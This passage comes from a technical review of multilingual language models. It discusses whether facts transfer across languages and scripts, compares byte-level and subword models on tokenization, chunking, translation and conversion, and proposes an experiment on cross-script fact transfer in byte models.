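Inserting the name in its original language at the start of the model's reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 2.1 points across three models on questions that crossed scripts, and by 0.5 points on the others. For Qwen3-235B, it closed more than a third of the accuracy gap between the two kinds of question. Part of the barrier is therefore a failure to recognise which person or thing the question is about.

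The models could also have had trouble matching names in the experiments with invented facts, because no other text links the Arabic and English spellings of "Arqous". Gaber and colleagues repeated the main tests with invented facts about people who had common first and last names, which the models would have seen often. Word-wise translation raised the score for English and Arabic from 1.3% to 8.7%. The results were noisier, but they suggest that unfamiliar names aren't the main reason the facts failed to transfer between languages.

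Sometimes a model has stored a fact but fails to retrieve it. Bandarkar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B on 387 examples of reasoning about what a name might have been in its original language. The model's accuracy on one of the two datasets rose from 18.1% to 18.9%. The examples weren't meant to teach the model the answers, so the small gain probably came from better use of facts it already had.

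Studies of real facts also find limited transfer. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a model trained on English and continued its training on Persian text from which they had removed selected facts. Under the strictest removal, most facts the model had learned in English were unavailable in Persian. Facts about Persian subjects, which are much rarer in English text, hardly transferred at all.

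*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo through its training and found that recall depends mainly on how often a fact appears, whatever the language. The model could still recall some facts rare in other languages because it had learned them in English, especially facts about relations involving named entities. Famous facts may appear in English far more than a thousand times, the highest number Gaber and colleagues tested, so some of them could transfer to other languages even with a very low equivalence score.

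## Models that read bytes instead of subwords

A byte-level model has no learned vocabulary. It reads the UTF-8 bytes of a text one at a time, so every language uses the same 256 symbols and no words are kept whole while others are split. If unequal or disjoint tokens caused a model to represent languages separately, that separation should disappear in a byte-level model. The test is imperfect, because UTF-8 uses more bytes per character for some scripts than for others.

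### One word in five languages

Here is the word for "water" as a byte-level model receives it:

| Language | Word | Bytes (hexadecimal) | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | water | 77 61 74 65 72 | 5 |
| Russian | вода | D0 B2 D0 BE D0 B4 D0 B0 | 8 |
| Hindi | पानी | E0 A4 AA E0 A4 BE E0 A4 A8 E0 A5 80 | 12 |
| Bengali | পানি | E0 A6 AA E0 A6 BE E0 A6 A8 E0 A6 BF | 12 |
| Chinese | 水 | E6 B0 B4 | 3 |

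The English word shares no bytes with any of the others. UTF-8 encodes unaccented Latin letters as single bytes with values below 128 and builds all multi-byte characters from values of 128 and above. In a byte model, English and Hindi therefore share spaces, digits and some punctuation but no letters, so their words still have almost no tokens in common.

Non-Latin scripts share some bytes, mostly by accident. In the words for "water", the byte BE ends both a Hindi vowel sign and the Russian letter "о", and the last two bytes of the Chinese word each end a Russian letter. Hindi and Bengali are a partial exception because Unicode lists the letters of the main Indian scripts in the same order, so corresponding letters often end in the same byte. Their words for "water" match in seven of twelve byte positions, although four of those matches are the E0 that starts every letter in both scripts.

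The Hindi word also takes 2.4 times as many bytes as the English one and four times as many as the Chinese one. In theory, the longer word needs little extra depth. The doubling construction of Rajaraman and colleagues takes four layers to collect the Hindi word's twelve bytes and three to collect the English word's five.

Splitting text into bytes fragments English as well as Hindi. A Hindi text has about as many characters as its English equivalent, so it probably takes no more than about three times as many bytes. Under Qwen3's tokenizer, it takes 4.46 times as many tokens. Moving from that tokenizer to bytes therefore narrows the gap, but by lengthening English proportionally more than Hindi. Moving from Sarvam-1's tokenizer to bytes widens the gap, because Hindi takes only 1.14 times as many tokens as English under that tokenizer.

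### Plain byte models

ByT5, which Xue and colleagues at Google published in 2022, feeds bytes straight into an ordinary network and puts most of its layers in the encoder, the part that reads the input. No particular layer is designed to form words, so training determines where in the encoder this happens. In *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024), Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues describe ByT5 as competitive with subword models trained on four times as much data, but say it takes a great deal of compute to run because every layer processes every byte.

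An early comparison suggests that training ByT5 on one language improves its performance in others. For *MonoByte*, Abonizio, de Souza and colleagues (2022) trained ten models with the architecture of the smallest ByT5, each on about 65 billion bytes of a single language (32 billion for Bengali). They fine-tuned and tested each model in its own language. ByT5 scored higher than the single-language models in the languages other than Portuguese, by 2.6 to 6.2 points on natural language inference and by 3.5 to 16.4 on question answering. In Portuguese, which had different test sets, the single-language model scored much higher than ByT5.

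ByT5 was trained on 16 times as much text as any one of these models. But that text covered 101 languages, with an average of only about 10 billion bytes each, so ByT5 probably did gain something from text in other languages. The size of the gain is harder to interpret, because Bengali gained most but its own model was also trained on the least text. That model had half as many bytes as the English model, and each Bengali letter takes three bytes, so it was trained on about a sixth as many letters.

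The same experiment gives a reason to distrust inference as a test of shared concepts. Abonizio and colleagues pretrained one model on Spanish words arranged in artificial nested patterns instead of real sentences. After fine-tuning, it averaged 65.5% on inference, compared with 73.4% for the models trained on real languages. On question answering, it scored 23.7, compared with 61.1 for those models.

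In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied where larger units form by asking a 28-layer model with a billion parameters to copy strings such as "quiet birds cross ocean waves daily" with the spaces removed. As the model wrote each byte of a word, its intermediate layers attended to the same few places in the source, near the ends of the original words. The model had evidently gathered each word's information there without spaces to mark the boundaries.

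To test whether later layers could work from such units alone, they cut prompts into spans of about four bytes, averaged the vectors in each span, and ran a range of layers on the averages. Scores recovered when the range started at about layer 17. Performance stayed close to normal when layers 21 to 27, a quarter of the network, ran on the averages.

Averaging mixes the vector that holds the finished word with the vectors of its unfinished beginnings, so it may fail well after the word is complete. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a word takes 17 layers to form. The averaging also applied only to the prompt, not to the bytes the model was writing. Csordás and colleagues found that late layers at earlier positions barely matter in Llama 3.1 70B. If that holds here, averaging them would do little harm whatever they contain. The control is evidence against this, since a subword model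 got much worse in nearly every range. But the control's spans were about four subwords long, so they usually covered several words. All the copying strings were English, so the experiment doesn't show whether a twelve-byte Hindi word takes more layers to form than a five-byte English one.

Wang and colleagues found that byte models predict text better than subword models with the same number of parameters, but worse than subword models trained with the same amount of computation. Passing the input through the subword model's layers four times closed most of the gap at equal size, so the byte models' advantage there seems to come largely from the extra computation needed to process longer sequences.

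### Grouping bytes inside the network

Several designs shorten the sequence after a few layers, which forces the model to combine bytes into larger units early. MrT5, by Kallini and colleagues, adds a learned gate to ByT5 that removes positions after the early encoder layers. The remaining positions must already contain whatever the removed bytes contributed, so the model must do at least part of the combining before the gate.

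The Byte Latent Transformer groups bytes by how predictable they are. A small byte model, trained on the same kind of text as the main one, estimates the uncertainty about each next byte,

$$H_i = -\sum_{v=0}^{255} p(v \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}) \log p(v \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

and a new group, or patch, begins wherever $H_i$ exceeds a threshold. In "George R.R. Martin", the "G" is hard to predict and becomes a patch of its own. The "e" after it is also uncertain, but the rest of the name then follows easily, so one patch runs from there to the end. A light local encoder turns each patch into a single vector, a large Transformer processes these vectors, and a local decoder turns the results back into bytes.

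The encoder can be as shallow as one layer because it has a lookup table. For every byte, the model adds stored vectors for the last three to eight bytes to the byte's own embedding. With the table, Pagnoni and colleagues got better predictions from one encoder layer and nine decoder layers (0.822 bits per byte) than from five of each (0.844). Without it, five of each was slightly better (0.843 against 0.850). This resembles Engram, in which a table did some of the work of early layers. But the table suits some scripts better than others, because eight bytes cover all of "northern" but less than three letters of a Hindi word.

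Splitting text by predictability can also make the splits unequal across languages again. Text in a language that is rare in the training data is harder for the small model to predict, so more of its bytes will exceed the threshold and its patches will probably be shorter.

H-Net learns its boundaries together with everything else. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, compare the encoder's vectors at neighbouring positions. If $q_t$ and $k_{t-1}$ are learned projections of the vectors at the current and previous byte, the boundary score is

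$$p_t = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{q_t^{\top} k_{t-1}}{\lVert q_t \rVert \, \lVert k_{t-1} \rVert}\right),$$

and a new chunk starts where $p_t$ is at least 0.5, that is, where the two projections point in sufficiently different directions. The first chunks form after four layers. In the two-stage version, another five layers then group these into longer chunks, so nine layers run before the main network begins.

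Hwang and colleagues trained separate two-stage models on English, Chinese and computer code, all with a target of nine bytes per chunk. The chunks averaged 6.9 bytes in English, 5.8 in Chinese and 7.2 in code. An English chunk was therefore a little longer than an average word with its space, and a Chinese chunk was just under two characters, a common length for a Chinese word. Chunks in both languages were about one word long, even though Chinese text has no spaces between words.

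The Chinese model also beat a subword Transformer that used Llama 3's tokenizer and the same amount of computation. It needed 0.703 bits per byte against 0.740, and scored 66.3% against 59.9% on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. However, longer chunks mean fewer steps through the main network, and the experimenters used the saved computation to give the main part of the H-Net 30 layers, compared with the subword model's 15. Either better units or the deeper network could explain the result.

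*H-Net++* (2025) applies a modified version of H-Net to Persian. The model's chunks came to match morphemes during training, and it reached 1.183 bits per byte, 0.159 lower than a Persian GPT-2. Persian words take many endings, so learned chunks may suit the language better than subwords chosen by frequency.

MYTE (Limisiewicz and colleagues, 2024) changes the text encoding but not the network. It gives common morphemes short byte codes, which evens out the length of text across languages. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) mentions this kind of encoding as a promising answer to UTF-8's bias towards Latin script. A model using MYTE still reads each code one byte at a time, so its layers have to put the morphemes together, though usually from fewer bytes. MYTE makes fragmentation more equal across languages, but morphemes that mean the same thing in two languages generally still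 have different codes.

### Translation by script

The broadest comparison with a matched subword model still dates from December 2024, and its models are weak by current standards. Pagnoni and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Byte Latent Transformer and a Llama 3 model on the same amount of text, then tested both on translation between English and 27 languages. The table groups the languages by how many bytes a typical letter takes and gives the average score for each group. Scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

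| Letters of the other language | Into English, subword | Into English, bytes | From English, subword | From English, bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly one byte (11 languages) | 20.2 | 21.0 | 10.9 | 11.6 |
| Two bytes (5) | 8.7 | 10.5 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Three bytes (11) | 5.5 | 8.5 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

Using bytes helped most with languages that subword tokenizers split most finely, but mainly when translating from those languages into English. Scores rose from 4.7 to 12.7 for Bengali and from 1.7 to 7.4 for Georgian. Gains were small when translating from English, and the byte model did worse than the subword model when translating into Vietnamese, Thai, Arabic, Urdu and Hindi.

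Script alone doesn't explain the improvement in reading. Hindi and Thai, which have three-byte letters, gained only 0.2 points each, while Armenian, which has two-byte letters, gained 4.6. Hindi and Thai already scored around 20 under the subword model, so the benefit seems to go to languages that the subword model could hardly read. For those languages, bytes evidently make it easier to get from the written form to a meaning that the model can express in English. But the byte model still fails to translate Odia, scoring only 2.7. Translation scores also don't show whether the model uses the same features for both languages or has learned a separate route for each.

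### Subword models converted to bytes

Training a competitive byte model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so developers have begun to convert existing subword models. *KazByte* (2026), for example, fits a byte-level adapter to Qwen models for Kazakh. These conversions also provide evidence about concepts, because the converted model has to use knowledge it learned under a different segmentation.

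Bolmo is a conversion of Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its local encoder has a single layer, but Minixhofer and colleagues kept the old table of subword embeddings. At each byte, the model receives

$$e_i = E_{\text{byte}}(x_i) + E_{\text{subword}}(x_1,\dots,x_i),$$

where the last term is the embedding of the longest old token that ends at that byte. They also trained the part that places boundaries to copy the old tokenizer, which it did with over 99% accuracy. Bolmo can therefore spell, and comes close to the original on general tests, but it is no test of removing tokens. The old token identities are still in its input, along with their bias towards English. The report on Bolmo adds that a larger local encoder could generally replace the old embeddings, which is further evidence that a lookup table and early layers can do the same work.

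A conversion from November 2026 removed the tokens completely. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, took Qwen3.8-27B, cut its vocabulary from 248,320 entries to the 256 bytes and some special symbols, and continued training all 64 layers with no patches. The two languages recovered at very different speeds:

| Point in training | English (bits per byte) | Chinese (bits per byte) |
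|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 4.43 | 3.02 |
| After 100 steps | 0.58 | 2.02 |
| End of first stage (2,077 steps) | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| End of second stage (6,761 more) | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Original subword model | 0.59 | 0.78 |

English started further behind but caught up almost immediately. The original model had probably already learned to assemble English words from letters, as the experiments with character-level prompts suggest. It rarely needed to do this for Chinese, because 99.4% of the Chinese characters in ordinary text had their own tokens and were not split into bytes.

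At the end of the first stage, Zhang and colleagues tested the model on twelve technical terms, such as "hash table" and "deadlock". It translated none of them correctly from English to Chinese, and six from Chinese to English. But it answered eleven of the twelve questions about the terms correctly when the questions were in English and the answers had to be in Chinese, and all twelve when the questions were in Chinese with the English term in brackets. The model still had the concepts and could write about them in Chinese, but it had lost the connection between the concepts and the Chinese words for them. After 3,000 steps of the second stage, it got all twelve Chinese terms right.

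The sample is very small, with only twelve terms, which the experimenters marked by hand. Still, this is unusually direct evidence that a model can have an intact representation of a concept but fail to activate it from the written word in one language. It also shows that more training can fix this failure without a better tokenizer.

The converted model did not fully recover the original's performance. Without extended reasoning, it scored 83.4% on a Chinese exam, down from 88.1%, while its score on a mainly English exam fell only from 79.4% to 78.1%, a difference within the margin of error. Its accuracy at identifying Chinese characters that sound alike dropped from 96.5% to 57.5%. The comparison did not include a subword model trained further on the same text, so some of the loss may come from the additional training rather than the switch to bytes. Minixhofer and colleagues included such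 a control for Bolmo and attribute most of its remaining gap to the continued training.

### Facts across scripts

In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that no one had tested whether byte-level models transfer facts across scripts. They suggest that a shared byte interface removes disjoint token identities, but it removes very few between English and Arabic because Arabic letters, like Hindi ones, share no byte values with English letters. Even matching symbols might not be enough for facts to transfer, since spelling Arabic in Latin letters didn't help their subword model.

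Reading bytes could push a model towards representations that languages share. A subword model keeps a separate embedding for each common word, so it can store a good deal about "water" in an embedding that Arabic text never uses. A byte's embedding can hold almost nothing about any one word, so a byte model has to build the word's vector in its layers, which all languages use. However, Gaber and colleagues' two copies of English also shared every layer, and facts still didn't transfer between them.

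The way to decide between these views is to repeat their experiment with invented facts on byte models, starting again with two copies of English. The second copy could differ from the first in its letters, in its length, or in both:

| Second copy of English | How it spells "water" | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | w a t e r | 5 |
| New letters | w′ a′ t′ e′ r′ | 5 |
| Longer | p q w p q a p q t p q e p q r | 15 |
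| Longer, with new letters | p q w′ p q a′ p q t′ p q e′ p q r′ | 15 |

Here w′ is a new symbol with its own embedding, and p and q are two extra symbols that carry no information. They imitate Hindi, where almost every letter begins with the bytes E0 A4 or E0 A5. The unchanged copy is just more English, so its equivalence score should be close to 100%. A drop in the score with new letters alone would measure the harm from disjoint symbols, and a drop with longer words alone would measure the harm from fragmentation.

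Each copy would need the same number of documents, because if the copies were matched by bytes, the longer ones would contain only a third as much text. The experimenters could also train the models at two depths, adjusting the width to keep the number of parameters equal, to see whether the longer spelling does more damage in a shallow model, as the layer-budget argument predicts. They could then record the layer at which a concept feature peaks on the last byte of a word, and patch that feature from one copy into the other to see whether the model can use it there.

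The next tests would use natural languages. English and Arabic are the obvious pair because scores for subword models already exist. Hindi and Bengali would reveal more about the effect of the bytes themselves. Their corresponding letters share a final byte only because of Unicode's ordering, and renumbering the Bengali bytes would remove that match without changing anything else about the language. Each byte model would need a subword counterpart trained on the same documents. Preferably, there would also be a second subword model that runs through its layers several times, as in Wang and colleagues' comparison, to account for the byte model's extra computation.

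The experiment would have to be larger than the original, in which 2,048 facts gave a 95% interval of about 6.5 points on either side of a score. Halving that interval would take roughly four times as many facts, as well as several training runs per setting. If a small byte model scored near the subword model's 0.9% for English and Arabic, but scored higher after the Arabic was translated word by word into English, the obstacle would be that the two languages have different words, however they are spelled. If the byte model scored close to 12.6% on ordinary Arabic, matching the subword model's score with translation, the separate embeddings of subword models would be the likelier cause.
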